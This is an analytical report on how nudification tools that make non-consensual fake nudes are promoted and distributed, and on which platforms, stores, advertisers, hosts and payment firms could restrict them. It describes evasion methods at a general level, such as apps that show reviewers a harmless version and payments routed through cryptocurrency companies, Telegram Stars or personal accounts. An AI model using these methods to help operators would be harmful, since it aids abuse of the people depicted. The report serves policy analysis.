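Teaching may therefore matter more than any single file. Of the named users who began making images during the study, 56.3% had exchanged posts with a teacher beforehand. Only 1.3% of comments came from people acting as teachers, so Medeiros and colleagues propose disrupting these teachers. The 56.3% figure doesn't establish that teaching turned these users into creators, because the study gives no comparable figure for named users who never posted an image. Anyone who posts a lot will eventually talk to a teacher, and someone determined to learn would seek one out.

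### How rewards drive promotion on Reddit

The Reddit forums mostly led people to commercial tools that require no files or training. Medeiros and colleagues identified 54 such apps and found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned them, or 4.7% of the total. One of those posts and comments contained the word "consent". Two-thirds of the users who mentioned an app also posted a referral link that could earn them credits.

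This promotion was spread across many people. The average promoter posted a link only 2.4 times, and many added theirs beneath someone else's popular post. One post about a bot for undressing people attracted more than 380 replies with referral links, some in such quick succession that the researchers suspect automated accounts. Banning a few prolific promoters on Reddit would therefore achieve less than banning a few prolific uploaders on Hugging Face.

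One app dominated the mentions until October 2025. Its operator then added a clause to its terms that allowed it to end reward programmes and take away users' credits. Mentions fell sharply, and most of the later ones were complaints about lost credits. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that a provider's actions can curb promotion.

This is reasonable evidence that people advertised the app because it paid them to, though it covers only one app and the operator might have changed something else at the same time. The study did not measure how many customers the app lost, and some of the app's users moved to competitors. The operator also acted in its own interest, so the case does not show how to restrain an unwilling operator. However, Reddit could weaken the same incentive by blocking referral links. Reddit had not banned any of the ten most active promoters from the forums where they posted.

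### Running the models as well as storing them

People who don't want to pay can find similar tools on Hugging Face itself. The company also hosts about 1.5 million "Spaces", small web apps that let visitors run a model in their browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), the AI Forensics report behind the test in which seven of nine image editors undressed a woman, also used a language model to examine the code of the most-liked Spaces for generating media. Only 3% checked the finished image, and none checked the prompt or the photograph. This method would miss a safeguard inside the model itself, and two of the nine editors did not comply, but it indicates that people who publish Spaces rarely add safeguards of their own.

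The researchers published their own image-editing Spaces to learn what visitors wanted. These recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were for undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the photograph, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved recognisable people.

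Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise the Spaces as sexual. But it could equally be too high, because someone who got an error may have reworded the same request several times. They kept no record of accounts, to protect privacy, so they can't tell how many people sent the requests. It is also unclear how many of the photographs showed real people. The small share of famous faces matters for judging Civitai's ban, because removing LoRAs of celebrities does not protect a private woman whose photograph someone uploads to an image editor.

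The report drew official attention within days. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content. In the United States, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to the company on 30 July. Her letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) cites press reports that Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards and was working on it. The company had reportedly said that it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked it to explain these limits and to say by 20 August how many Spaces it had found and removed. Hugging Face does not appear to have published those figures. In November, after Nvidia had bought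 the company, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still questioned how it was enforcing its content policy, this time over models with their safety features removed.

The technical objection has some force. Anyone can write a Space, and each handles text and images in its own way, so a single filter for all of them would be difficult to build. But Hugging Face could find the worst Spaces without one. On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can make synthetic NCII, and it had already used the prototype to find some that could. Hugging Face could run such a test whenever someone publishes or changes a Space, and block any that fail until their makers add a safeguard. The main burden would fall on makers of general image editors, many of whom would have to add a check they now leave out. People could still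 download the same model and run it at home, but most people who use a Space chose it to avoid doing that.

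## Whether app stores, search engines and advertisers keep the tools out of reach

People who don't want to run a model themselves have to find a tool that someone else runs. Apple and Google prohibit nudification apps in their stores, and Meta prohibits advertisements for them on Facebook and Instagram. By late 2026 the app stores had made the tools harder to find by name, but outside testers still found them easily.

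### Three audits of the app stores

The Tech Transparency Project, a US group that investigates large technology companies, searched the Apple and Google app stores three times in 2026 and tested the apps that came up. Its testers used AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist, and asked each app to undress a clothed woman or, if it was a face-swap app, to put her face on a naked body. The group published the results as *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* in January, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* in April and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* in October.

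| Audit | How the testers found apps | Apps counted | Downloads | Revenue | Removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Terms such as "nudify" and "undress", plus a list from the broadcaster CNBC | 55 on Google and 47 on Apple, with 38 in both stores | 705 million | $117 million | 31 by Google, 27 or 28 by Apple |
| April | Top 10 results for each of seven terms | 20 of 49 on Google, 18 of 46 on Apple | 483 million | $122 million | 7 by Google, 15 by Apple |
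| October | Top 15 results for each of 14 terms, from accounts for a 13-year-old boy | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | No full count; Apple says it had already removed 28 |

The October figures include more than nudification. The testers had added ordinary search terms such as "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", so the 135 apps include general editors that many customers use for other things. The download and revenue figures, from the analytics firm AppMagic, cover every use of an app. The 64 different apps in the January audit had earned an average of about $1.8 million each, compared with $29 million for the October apps. This sixteenfold difference is much more likely to come from the later audit picking up bigger, more general products than from nudification becoming that much more lucrative in nine months.

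The $3.9 billion is the apps' revenue from all uses, including those other than nudification. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, wrongly describes it as money that Apple and Google made from nudification. The stores take up to 30% of in-app purchases, so their share would be at most about $1.2 billion, also from all uses of the apps.

The audits don't show a trend either, because the testers changed the search terms, the number of results they checked and the type of account. In January the group also used a broad definition, counting apps that put a woman in a bikini as well as those that made her naked. It tried only free features and judged some paid apps by the templates on their home screens.

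The audits show that nudification apps remained in the stores after the removals. Apple and Google each deleted more than half of the apps that the group reported in January. But in April, about 40% of the top results for terms such as "nudify" and "face swap" could still make a woman appear nude or scantily clad. The stores also helped people find these apps. In three of the seven Apple searches, the first result was an advertisement that Apple had sold and placed for such an app. Apple's autocomplete suggested phrases that led to nine nudification apps, and Google's led to two.

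Age limits offered little protection. Both companies base an app's age rating on what its developer tells them, and in April the testers found 31 nudification apps rated suitable for minors. In October the 13-year-old's accounts could download dozens, with or without parental controls.

### Blocked words

ISD found no apps when it searched for the usual terms in June 2026, but the October audit found 135. The two results are compatible. By October, both stores were blocking searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", and Apple was also blocking "AI NSFW", but the Tech Transparency Project found that nine other terms still worked on Apple's store and ten on Google's, including "face swap", "AI photo to video" and "AI try on".

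An empty results page can mean that a store has removed the apps or only that it has blocked the search term. ISD took its June result as a sign that the stores had acted against apps openly sold for undressing people. But if the stores were already blocking those searches in June, ISD would have found nothing however many apps remained.

The blocks probably still deter some people. In April, a boy who typed "nudify" got a list of apps, many of which worked. Now he has to think of another term and try several editors until one works. Nobody has measured how many people give up at that point, and he can skip the extra work if he sees an advertisement or a forum post that names an app to install.

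Removing an app from a store doesn't stop people who already have it from using it. In October, apps that Apple and Google had removed kept working on the test phones.

### Apps that change after approval

Some developers get past app store review by hiding what their apps do. In early November 2026, the magazine WIRED described a network of more than 400 apps and websites, many of which claimed to offer things like language lessons or workout coaching. The software developer Michael Tsai quotes the investigation in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (2026). Once installed, these apps contacted the developer's server, which determined whether they showed a harmless version or one that made explicit images and videos from uploaded photographs. Bouchaud of AI Forensics, who examined the code, found that people who came through an advertisement on Meta's platforms could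 be shown the explicit version, while a reviewer at Apple or Google, who hadn't, could see only a language app.

The network had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens a week. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that researchers traced it to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company. Apple removed 19 of the apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). The larger figure of nearly 400 includes websites and apps in Google's store, so it doesn't show how many apps Apple left in place. But an operator who can publish dozens of apps a week loses little when a store deletes one.

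Apple had changed its rules shortly before WIRED's report. Three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the October audit, Apple explicitly banned apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rule against hidden or dormant features. *Apple updates App Store rules* (Moon, 2026) covered the change on 17 October. Apple said in its notice that it had long prohibited pornographic apps and hidden features. Tsai therefore doubts that new wording will help, since reviewers can't detect this kind of deception in advance and can only punish it later.

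He is right about the apps that deceive reviewers, because their developers were already breaking the old rules. The new wording could matter more for apps that don't deceive reviewers but have no filter against nudity.

Stricter punishment could also hurt honest developers. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's app reviews, writes that since about mid-2026 reviewers have been closing developers' accounts for misleading behaviour, apparently without oversight. A developer whose account is closed loses every app it owns. In one case, Apple's notice to the maker of an AI photo app identified no app, version, date or screenshot. Shoemaker doesn't say how many closures were mistaken, but the complaint resembles those that adult performers make about banks.

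### Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

The hidden apps depended on advertising, since someone looking for a nudification tool would have no reason to install what looked like a language course. Meta could therefore cut off many of their customers, and it had known about the problem for some time. In June 2025 it acknowledged that advertisers were evading its checks with innocuous wording, replacement web addresses and networks of related accounts. It announced better detection, sued one app maker and said it was sharing the web addresses of nudification services with other companies through Lantern, an industry programme.

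The advertisements continued. ISD found that advertisers had posted identical ads for one tool more than 600 times between April and July 2025. Meta eventually removed some, but others seem to have run for months. In July 2026 the Tech Transparency Project reported that thousands of ads for nudification apps carried the name of one of Meta's main advertising partners in China. In September it identified 332 paid ads on Facebook and Instagram that contained apparent child sexual abuse material. Of these, 298 led to AI image and video apps in the Apple or Google stores.

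The largest count comes from AI Forensics, which matched more than 84,000 Meta ads to 444 connected apps between 1 January and November 2026, or about 275 a day. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Ron Wyden (2026) and two colleagues set this beside what Meta had told WIRED:

| What Meta reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Ads linked to the network's domains, most of them already removed | More than 3,000 |
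| Advertising accounts it acted against | 11,600 |
| Business pages it acted against | More than 4,700 |
| Users it acted against | 5,200 |
| Other pages it acted against | 15,000 |
| Apps it blocked from advertising | 209 |

Meta took most of these steps after WIRED sent it more than 400 of the network's domains. In 2025, it had banned the Hong Kong company from advertising, but said the company had kept trying to advertise by other means.

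AI Forensics counted about 28 times as many ads as Meta, possibly because Meta looked for ads linked to the domains and could have missed ads that sent people to an app store. Either way, the ban on the company didn't stop the campaign, perhaps because an advertiser with 11,600 accounts can keep running ads even if it loses some every day. Meta could make replacement accounts harder to get by checking who is behind them, or by holding its advertising partners responsible for the clients they bring.

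Neither figure measures how many people installed an app or made an image. The ads could still have mattered a great deal, because they reach people who weren't looking for a tool and show them which app to install.

### Whether a store can require safeguards

Many apps that can make fake nudes have no hidden version and don't advertise the ability. For *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) searched both stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps. They tested the 155 working apps that let users supply both the face and the body. Most of the others had no face-swap feature, offered only the developer's own pictures, failed to run or were no longer in the store.

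In each app, the researchers tried to put a clothed person's face on a naked body. They used four pairs of AI-generated images to cover men and women with light and dark skin.

| Result | Apple | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made all four nude images | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Made some of them | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Refused all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |

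They did not try to defeat any safeguards, so these failures occurred in ordinary use. The search used only one term and the test left out video, so the stores probably hold more unsafe apps than the test found.

The unsafe apps on Google's store had almost 60 million downloads in total, according to an extract from the news site Indicator that beSpacific published as *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores could be used* (2026). The ten highest-earning apps still on Apple's store netted about $186,000 in a month. These figures cover only face-swap apps, and most customers may have used them harmlessly, but they give a better sense of a typical product's scale than October's figures in the billions.

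None of the 155 store descriptions mentioned nudification. Popular apps were no safer than obscure ones, and apps whose terms required the consent of the person depicted were no more likely to refuse. A store therefore can't identify unsafe apps by reading what developers write. It has to test each app with more than one picture, because of the 16 apps that refused only some of the images, eight failed only on a person with dark skin.

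At the time of the test, Google required apps offering generative AI to prevent users from making prohibited content, and Apple had no equivalent rule. Of Apple's apps, 68 made all four images, compared with about 50 if they had failed as often as Google's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but Google's rule may not be the cause, because the two stores carry apps from different developers and the search may have turned up different kinds of product. Google was evidently not checking most of its apps either, since 59% of them failed.

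Developers who want to comply usually can. Of the 98 apps whose privacy policies discussed face data, 81 processed it on a server, where the developer can inspect each picture. Of the 155 apps, 30 already refused every nude image. The Tech Transparency Project's retests suggest that pressure works on some developers. Three apps that made nudes in January refused to in April, though all three would still put a woman in a bikini. A Polish developer said it had strengthened the checks in its Android app within a day or so of hearing about the problem.

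A requirement of this kind would combine the two approaches, because the store would use its control over distribution to make whoever runs the model add a safeguard. It would restrict lawful users fairly little. People could still put a friend's face on a film star, and adults who want consensual sexual images would lose little that the stores allow now, since both already exclude pornography.

The company that supplies the model could also protect many apps at once. In April, Grok's own phone apps refused to undress women in the Tech Transparency Project's tests. But another company's app, which sent pictures to Grok, returned a topless image. Its developer said he hadn't known that Grok could do this and had since tightened the moderation settings. xAI had apparently left those settings to its customers. If xAI had enforced the same limits on customers as in its own apps, neither Apple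 nor the developer would have needed to catch the problem.

Daffalla and colleagues recommend that stores regularly test a sample of AI image apps for missing safeguards. They also want legislators to protect testers who use AI-generated nudes for this purpose. Such tests should catch careless developers, but to catch deceptive ones, the stores would also have to install apps the way customers do, by following the advertisements, and repeat the tests after approval.

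### Pressure on Apple and Google

US law gives app stores little reason to do this work. Daffalla and colleagues explain that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely protects stores from liability for what people do with the apps. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rule applies to services where people share images, while a store distributes only the software. In Britain, ISD points out that the Online Safety Act requires social networks and search engines, but not app stores, to assess the risk of illegal content. ISD wants the government to extend the Act to app stores.

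Officials have pressed the companies anyway. San Francisco demanded the removal of nudification apps in July 2026, according to Tsai. On 18 November, Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján wrote to Apple, Google and Meta, asking for answers by 9 December. Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) quotes their doubts about whether the stores can recognise repeat offenders, break up coordinated networks and "monitor apps after approval".

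Apple told The Guardian that it had removed 28 of the apps in the October audit before receiving the report, and had acted against others that broke its rules, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026). The early removals suggest that Apple finds some apps without outside help. Apple also objected that the testers had used older software without its latest parental controls and age ratings. That answers only part of the criticism, because parental controls don't stop an adult from using an app to digitally undress a colleague.

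In all three audits, the stores removed more apps after outsiders identified them. Apple also rewrote its rules within days of an enquiry about the October audit. Publicity therefore seems to be an effective form of pressure, but it works app by app and depends on a small group of researchers to keep testing.

### What search engines could remove

Many nudification tools are websites, so they don't need an app store. ISD used SimilarWeb's estimates to break down how people reached the ten largest sites between December 2025 and February 2026.

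| Route to the site | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, such as typing the address or using a bookmark | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Social networks | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

If every search engine removed every link to these ten sites, and everyone who would have used a search result gave up, visits over the three months would fall by 25%, from 161 million to about 121 million. That is the most delisting could achieve at first. Some searchers would surely find another way in, because people often use a search engine to reach a site whose name they already know. If half of the searchers did, visits would fall by 12.5%.

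Search engines could also delist articles that recommend the tools. ISD found such articles among the top results on Google, Bing and Yahoo, including one on a crochet website. These articles account for some of the visits that come through links on other websites. If all visits through such links had begun with a search, the maximum reduction would rise to 41%, but the true figure must be lower because people also reach the linking pages in other ways.

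Over a longer period, delisting could do more than these figures suggest. Some of the people who now visit a site directly must have first found it through a search, and if fewer newcomers arrive, the site will eventually have fewer regular users. How quickly this happens depends on how long customers stay, which the traffic figures don't measure. The effect on the number of images is even harder to predict, because regular users may make more images per visit than people who are only curious.

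No published study appears to have measured the effect of delisting nudification sites from search engines. An earlier ISD study, described in 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*, found the tools through simple searches on Google and Bing. ISD found them again on the first page of results in 2026, after the state attorneys general had asked search companies for limits. Yet when ISD asked six chatbots, including Google's and Microsoft's, for a list of nudification apps, all six refused. One plain request is a weak test, but the refusals suggest that both companies can recognise what the user wants and have been less strict in their search engines.

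Social networks matter less to these ten sites but still sent them almost two million visits a month. YouTube supplied 31% of that traffic and X 23%. Some YouTube videos advertised discount codes for particular tools, despite YouTube's rules against linking to sexually explicit sites. On X, 3,674 accounts posted links to a single tool more than 7,000 times between November 2025 and April 2026, often in identical words.

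If search engines, linking websites, social networks and advertisers had all refused to send visitors, they could have directly prevented at most 47% of the visits. The other visitors already knew where to go and could keep coming back as long as the site stayed online and could take payments.

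## Whether cutting off payments and hosting closes the tools

To serve its regular customers, a nudification site needs other companies to deliver its pages, keep its web address working and process its payments. Many of these suppliers are large companies whose terms already forbid illegal use, so campaigners hope these companies could close the tools by refusing to serve them.

### What each refusal costs the operator

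A domain registrar sells website addresses. The internet-industry journal dotmagazine (2026) explains that if the registrar suspends a site's address, the pages and the model remain on the operator's server, and he can point a new address at them. A new address costs a few dollars. He loses the old address's place in search results and the visitors who had bookmarked it. This could hurt, since so many customers come directly to the site.

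A content-delivery network, such as Cloudflare, sits between a site and its visitors. It stores copies of the site's pages near the visitors, absorbs floods of hostile traffic, and hides the location of the site's server. A site that loses this service becomes slower and easier to attack, and people who want to complain can more easily find out who hosts it.

The hosting company runs the server, so if it refuses service, the site goes offline until the operator loads a copy elsewhere. The operator also needs graphics processors to run the model, unless he rents access to another operator's model. Gibson and colleagues found such access on sale for $20 to $299.

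Sign-in providers let customers log in with an existing Google, Apple or Discord account. Without that option, customers have to register with an email address and a password, which may put off impulsive visitors. However, four of the 20 sites Gibson and colleagues studied let people begin without logging in.

Card payments are the hardest to replace. Before a business can accept cards, a processor or bank has to decide whether to take on the business and its risks, according to PYMNTS's *Nuvei Case Turns Chargebacks Into an FTC Warning Sign* (2026). Nobody has timed how long nudification sites take to recover from each refusal, so the times below are rough estimates for a competent operator with a backup.

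| Supplier that refuses | Time to replace | What the operator may not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | Hours | Direct visitors and search ranking |
| Content-delivery network | Hours to a day | Concealment, if the new network is less protective |
| Hosting company | A day or a few days | Anything he failed to back up |
| Sign-in provider | Hours | Customers who won't create a new login |
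| Card processor | Days to weeks; hours if he switches to cryptocurrency | Customers who will pay only by card |

If large hosting companies all refused to host nudification tools, operators could turn to "bulletproof" hosts, which lease servers to criminals and ignore complaints. *Bulletproof Hosting* (Arnold, 2026) describes how the anti-abuse organisation Spamhaus puts pressure on the network carriers, data centres and address brokers that these hosts need. But the security company Intel 471 reported in August 2026 that newcomers had replaced the large bulletproof hosts that had fallen, leaving a more fragmented market. That would make a nudification site's next host harder to predict.

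### A few suppliers behind many sites

ISD ran an automated survey of the registration records, certificates and server responses of the 181 sites it studied. Cloudflare provided content delivery and protection for 104 of them (about 58%), and another 28 used the web hosting company Vercel. Namecheap had registered 65 of the addresses (36%), while GoDaddy and Cloudflare's registrar had each registered about 12%.

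Lakatos found a similar pattern in an earlier audit for the news site Indicator, *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, which reviewed 85 sites by hand and inspected their source code. Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites, and 53 offered Google sign-in. The two samples probably overlap, so they don't cover separate parts of the market, but the studies used different methods and both found that a few mainstream companies serve most of the sites.

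The same providers recur among sites that publish fakes. *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (Cole, 2026) describes a study by Hany Farid, Sophie Nightingale and Sarah Morgan of 88 sites hosting synthetic NCII. Cloudflare supplied the largest share of services, and Namecheap was the main registrar.

Some of this concentration reflects what most web developers use. Cloudflare serves about a fifth of all websites and gives away its basic service, so an operator can sign up without speaking to anyone. Some of the figures also count the same dependency twice. ISD found that Google had issued the security certificates for 58% of the sites it studied, but Cloudflare obtains certificates from Google for its customers, so Google may have no direct relationship with many of these operators.

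However, some operators run several sites, so the market is more concentrated than it appears from these figures. Nine of ISD's domains used one internet address and the same site icon, and ten others shared an address at Vercel. Closing one operator's account could therefore disable several sites at once, though the operator may keep spare sites with other suppliers in case this happens. Registration records did not show the owners of 144 domains, so a supplier would often have to find the connections in its own billing records.

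ISD found no sign that the suppliers knew which of their customers ran nudification tools. Google told Cole that it could not investigate the findings about the 88 sites without a list of their domains. Publishing the domains would advertise the sites, but researchers could send the list privately to the companies and then see which ones acted on it.

### Why a card logo proves little

Anyone can copy the Visa logo onto a web page. A nudification site has a reason to do so, because customers may trust a checkout that looks familiar. ISD's automated survey found references to these companies:

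| Payment company | Sites with a reference, of 181 |
|---|---|
| Square | 39 |
| Stripe | 27 |
| PayPal | 20 |
| Visa | 19 |
| Mastercard | 14 |

ISD did not check whether any of these sites could take a payment through the company named. Stripe's total consists of 25 mentions in page content and only two scripts, which are pieces of code that a page loads. A script is better evidence than a mention, but it may belong to an account that Stripe has since closed. The figure for Square may also be inflated, since "square" is a common word for the shape of a picture.

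The only sure way to identify a merchant account is to start a payment and see who receives the money. ISD followed payments through to the processor on 28 of the busier sites and found that options labelled as card payments went through cryptocurrency companies.

Automated surveys can miss payment methods as well as report ones that a site doesn't accept. ISD's software found references to cryptocurrency on only 24 of the 181 sites, or 13%. Gibson and colleagues, who checked each site by hand, found it on 17 of 20. The samples differ, because theirs covered popular sites in July 2024. But much of the gap probably arises because some sites create a new cryptocurrency address for each sale, which ISD's software couldn't detect.

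### How customers pay

Of the 20 sites, eight offered PayPal, seven took credit cards and five accepted only cryptocurrency. Four gave discounts of 10% to 20% for paying in cryptocurrency, which suggests that operators value cryptocurrency payments and that some customers need an incentive to use them. Operators therefore seem prepared to lose card payments, but they would probably lose some sales as a result.

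A customer who owns no cryptocurrency can still pay by card through a cryptocurrency company, which sends the equivalent in digital currency to the tool's operator. The customer's bank sees a purchase from that company, and the operator doesn't need a merchant account. Lakatos found that some sites used Coinbase, Mercuryo, PayPal or Telegram to take card payments, either directly or through an intermediary.

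This arrangement moves the choke point to the cryptocurrency company. The company needs its own bank and card processor, so it could lose its business if it ignores complaints. It can also refuse to send money to a particular operator without affecting anyone else. But the operator can keep changing the address where he receives money, so the company would have to investigate who was behind each one.

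Telegram offers a similar way around payment cutoffs. Customers buy its in-app currency, Stars, through Apple's or Google's store and spend it with a bot. At least four of ISD's 28 sites accepted Stars, and many Telegram bots accepted only Stars or other in-app payments. Apple and Google see only that someone bought Stars, which have many harmless uses. Telegram can see which bot receives them, so it is much better placed to refuse the payment. ISD identified at least 36 nudification bots on Telegram, some of which told users where to find a replacement if Telegram removed them.

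One busy site also recruited people to accept customers' money through their personal accounts on payment apps and forward it, advertising earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. These payments would look like transfers between individuals rather than sales by a business. But the site had to find and trust these helpers, and each risked losing an account.

#### Commissions and profit margins

Some sites also pay people to bring in customers. Eight of the 20 sites in Gibson and colleagues' study ran affiliate programmes, and the six that disclosed a rate paid between 25% and 50% of the revenue from new customers. ISD found one site that claimed to have paid out more than $2.6 million at rates of up to 40%. If that is true, its affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales. The claim comes from an advertisement to recruit affiliates, so the site had a reason to exaggerate.

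These commissions suggest that operators have money to spare. The 19 automated sites charged an average of 31 cents an image at the cheapest paid tier. An operator who can give away a quarter or half of a sale can probably afford a more expensive payment company if others refuse service. Higher fees alone are therefore unlikely to close the larger sites, though they might close small ones or lead operators to cut the commissions that pay for promotion.

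Payment refusals could also reduce free use. Each free image uses some of the operator's computing time, and operators have less reason to offer free images if few visitors can pay.

### The attorneys general's request

In an August 2025 letter, the State Attorneys General (2025) asked Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay to describe how they find and cut off sellers of synthetic NCII and the tools that make it, and to commit to doing more. The signatories came from 44 states and three territories, according to Payments Dive, a trade publication.

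The letter asked the companies to look for such sellers themselves instead of waiting for complaints. It pointed to sites that displayed the companies' logos, though a logo is weak evidence that a company was handling a site's payments. It acknowledged that some payment platforms had already acted. It set no deadline and threatened no penalty.

Mastercard told Payments Dive that it had "zero tolerance for unlawful activity" and investigated cases that it saw or heard about. It was describing its existing practice, and it gave no figure for closed accounts. The other five companies did not immediately respond to the publication. None of the six appears to have published a full reply to the attorneys general.

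Visa took a similar position when a shareholder group asked it to report on payments for deepfake pornography and AI-generated child abuse material, arguing that its existing ban on illegal activity was enough, according to Payment Expert's *Why payments firms are being pulled into AI accountability debates* (2026). The article adds that a charge for "digital content" or "online services" reveals little about what the customer bought. But a processor can look at a merchant's website before approving the merchant, and most nudification sites are open about what they sell.

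Checking the website is less useful when the merchant hides its connection to the tool. One of the busiest sites in ISD's survey had company registrations in England and Belize and terms of service under Estonian law. One company collected the money and another provided the service, so a payment processor that checked only the company collecting the money might see nothing wrong.

### No before-and-after evidence

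No published study appears to have compared a nudification tool's traffic, prices or sales before and after a supplier dropped it. The concentration of suppliers shows which companies could affect many sites by refusing service, but not how large the effect would be, which depends on how many operators recover and how many customers follow them. MrDeepFakes closed in 2025 after a supplier withdrew, but the site's main role was to share fakes, so its closure does not show how losing a supplier affects a nudification tool.

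Traffic to nudification sites does not appear to have fallen much after the issue gained attention in 2025. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reported more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. The attorneys general wrote their letter between those two dates. But nobody knows how many of the ten sites lost a supplier, so the increase doesn't show that cut-offs fail. At most, it shows that publicity and requests had not shrunk this part of the market within two months.

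Google sign-in also remained common on nudification sites. It appeared on 12 of 20 sites in July 2024, on 53 of 85 in Lakatos's audit, and on six of the ten leading sites in late 2025, or about 60% each time. The samples differ, and Google may have closed some accounts while operators opened others.

A useful test would compare sites that lost a payment or hosting provider with similar sites that did not, and would track whether operators reopened at new addresses. Without that comparison, closures that would have happened anyway could be credited to the cutoff. Gibson and colleagues found 24 sites for their sample, but four had gone offline by the final visits, and the researchers did not establish why.

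### What happened when other trades lost their banks

The idea that payments are a weak point comes largely from research on spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) followed nearly a billion links from spam emails to the shops behind them, which sold medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. They placed more than a hundred orders to learn which banks collected the money. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. The shops could replace an address or server cheaply, but switching banks meant set-up fees, checks and a delay of days or weeks.

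Levchenko and colleagues identified a promising target but did not test what would happen if the banks refused. *Priceless* (McCoy and colleagues, 2012) came closer to testing this. It tracked which banks the shops used over two years while brand owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks. Because of the complaints, many shops lost their merchant accounts. Sellers of pirated software suffered badly, and some affiliate programmes stopped trading. Others changed banks or screened their customers to keep out investigators. The complaints worked best when brand owners kept making them, since a shop that had found a new bank could soon lose that one too.

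Online cigarette sales offer a clearer before-and-after comparison. US states worked with card companies in the early 2000s to curb these sales, and the California Attorney General still cites the progress they made. Ribisl and colleagues (2011) studied the 2005 agreements in which the major card companies and private delivery firms agreed to stop handling these sales. The share of sellers accepting cards or PayPal fell from 99.2% to 37.4%. More sellers closed each year, but so many new ones opened that the total rose. Traffic to the 50 sites that had been most popular nevertheless fell by more than two thirds.

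The agreements would therefore have looked like a failure if judged by the number of sites, but traffic to the leading sellers suggests that they worked. Neither figure is conclusive. The delivery firms' withdrawal may have caused part of the fall in traffic, and customers who moved to new sellers would not appear in the traffic of the original 50.

#### Websites that sell attacks

The closest parallel to nudification tools may be "booters", websites that let people with little skill pay to knock someone else offline. They deliver a cheap digital service within minutes, and their customers include many teenagers. Outsiders can see and count the attacks, which they can't do with nudified images.

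*Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2016) examined leaked customer records from three booters. At two of them, 15% and 23% of registered users had paid. At the third, which accepted only Bitcoin, 176 of 12,935 had paid, or about 1%. This suggests that losing ordinary payment methods can drive away most potential customers. But the third booter was notorious and its records covered only about a month, so many people may have registered out of curiosity. Bitcoin was also harder to buy in early 2015 than it is now, when a checkout page can convert a card payment into Bitcoin.

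Police have repeatedly seized booters' addresses, which provides evidence of what happens when a site loses its domain. *Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) found that an FBI operation in December 2018, which combined seizures with arrests, reduced attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. Taking down a single booter had a much briefer effect.

A larger campaign began in December 2022. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half the sites seized in the campaign's first wave returned, after a median of one day. All those seized in the second wave returned, after a median of two days. The new addresses drew 80% to 90% less traffic than the old ones. The first wave cut the number of attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but the second had little visible effect. The overall reduction in attacks and visits lasted at most about six weeks.

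Booters lost traffic when they moved to new addresses, which is encouraging because nudification sites also depend heavily on direct visits. But the number of attacks recovered, so customers must have found other booters or learned the new addresses. So a drop in one operator's traffic doesn't necessarily mean that abuse has fallen.

Private companies have also tried to close a site without the police. In late 2022 Cloudflare and several other suppliers dropped Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns. It suffered outages for several weeks and then returned. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2024) found that the forum's activity and traffic ended up at about half their previous level. This is the best evidence that infrastructure companies can have a lasting effect on a site by refusing to serve it, even when they fail to close it. But the suppliers all acted against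 one well-known target, while ISD alone lists 181 nudification sites.

#### How far the comparison holds

| Condition | Spam shops and cigarettes | Booters | Nudification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers lack an easy substitute for cards | Largely | Partly | No longer; cryptocurrency companies and Telegram provide one |
| The seller needs a delivery firm | Yes, except for software | No | No |
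| Someone with resources keeps complaining | Brand owners and state governments | Police | Mostly researchers, journalists and campaigners |
| Outsiders can measure the result | Partly | Yes, by counting attacks | Only through traffic and prices |

The biggest difference is in payments. A spam shop that lost its bank in 2011 had few other ways to charge ordinary customers, but most nudification sites already have another way to do so. Closing merchant accounts would therefore probably achieve less now than it did then, unless the card networks also required cryptocurrency companies to stop serving the tools.

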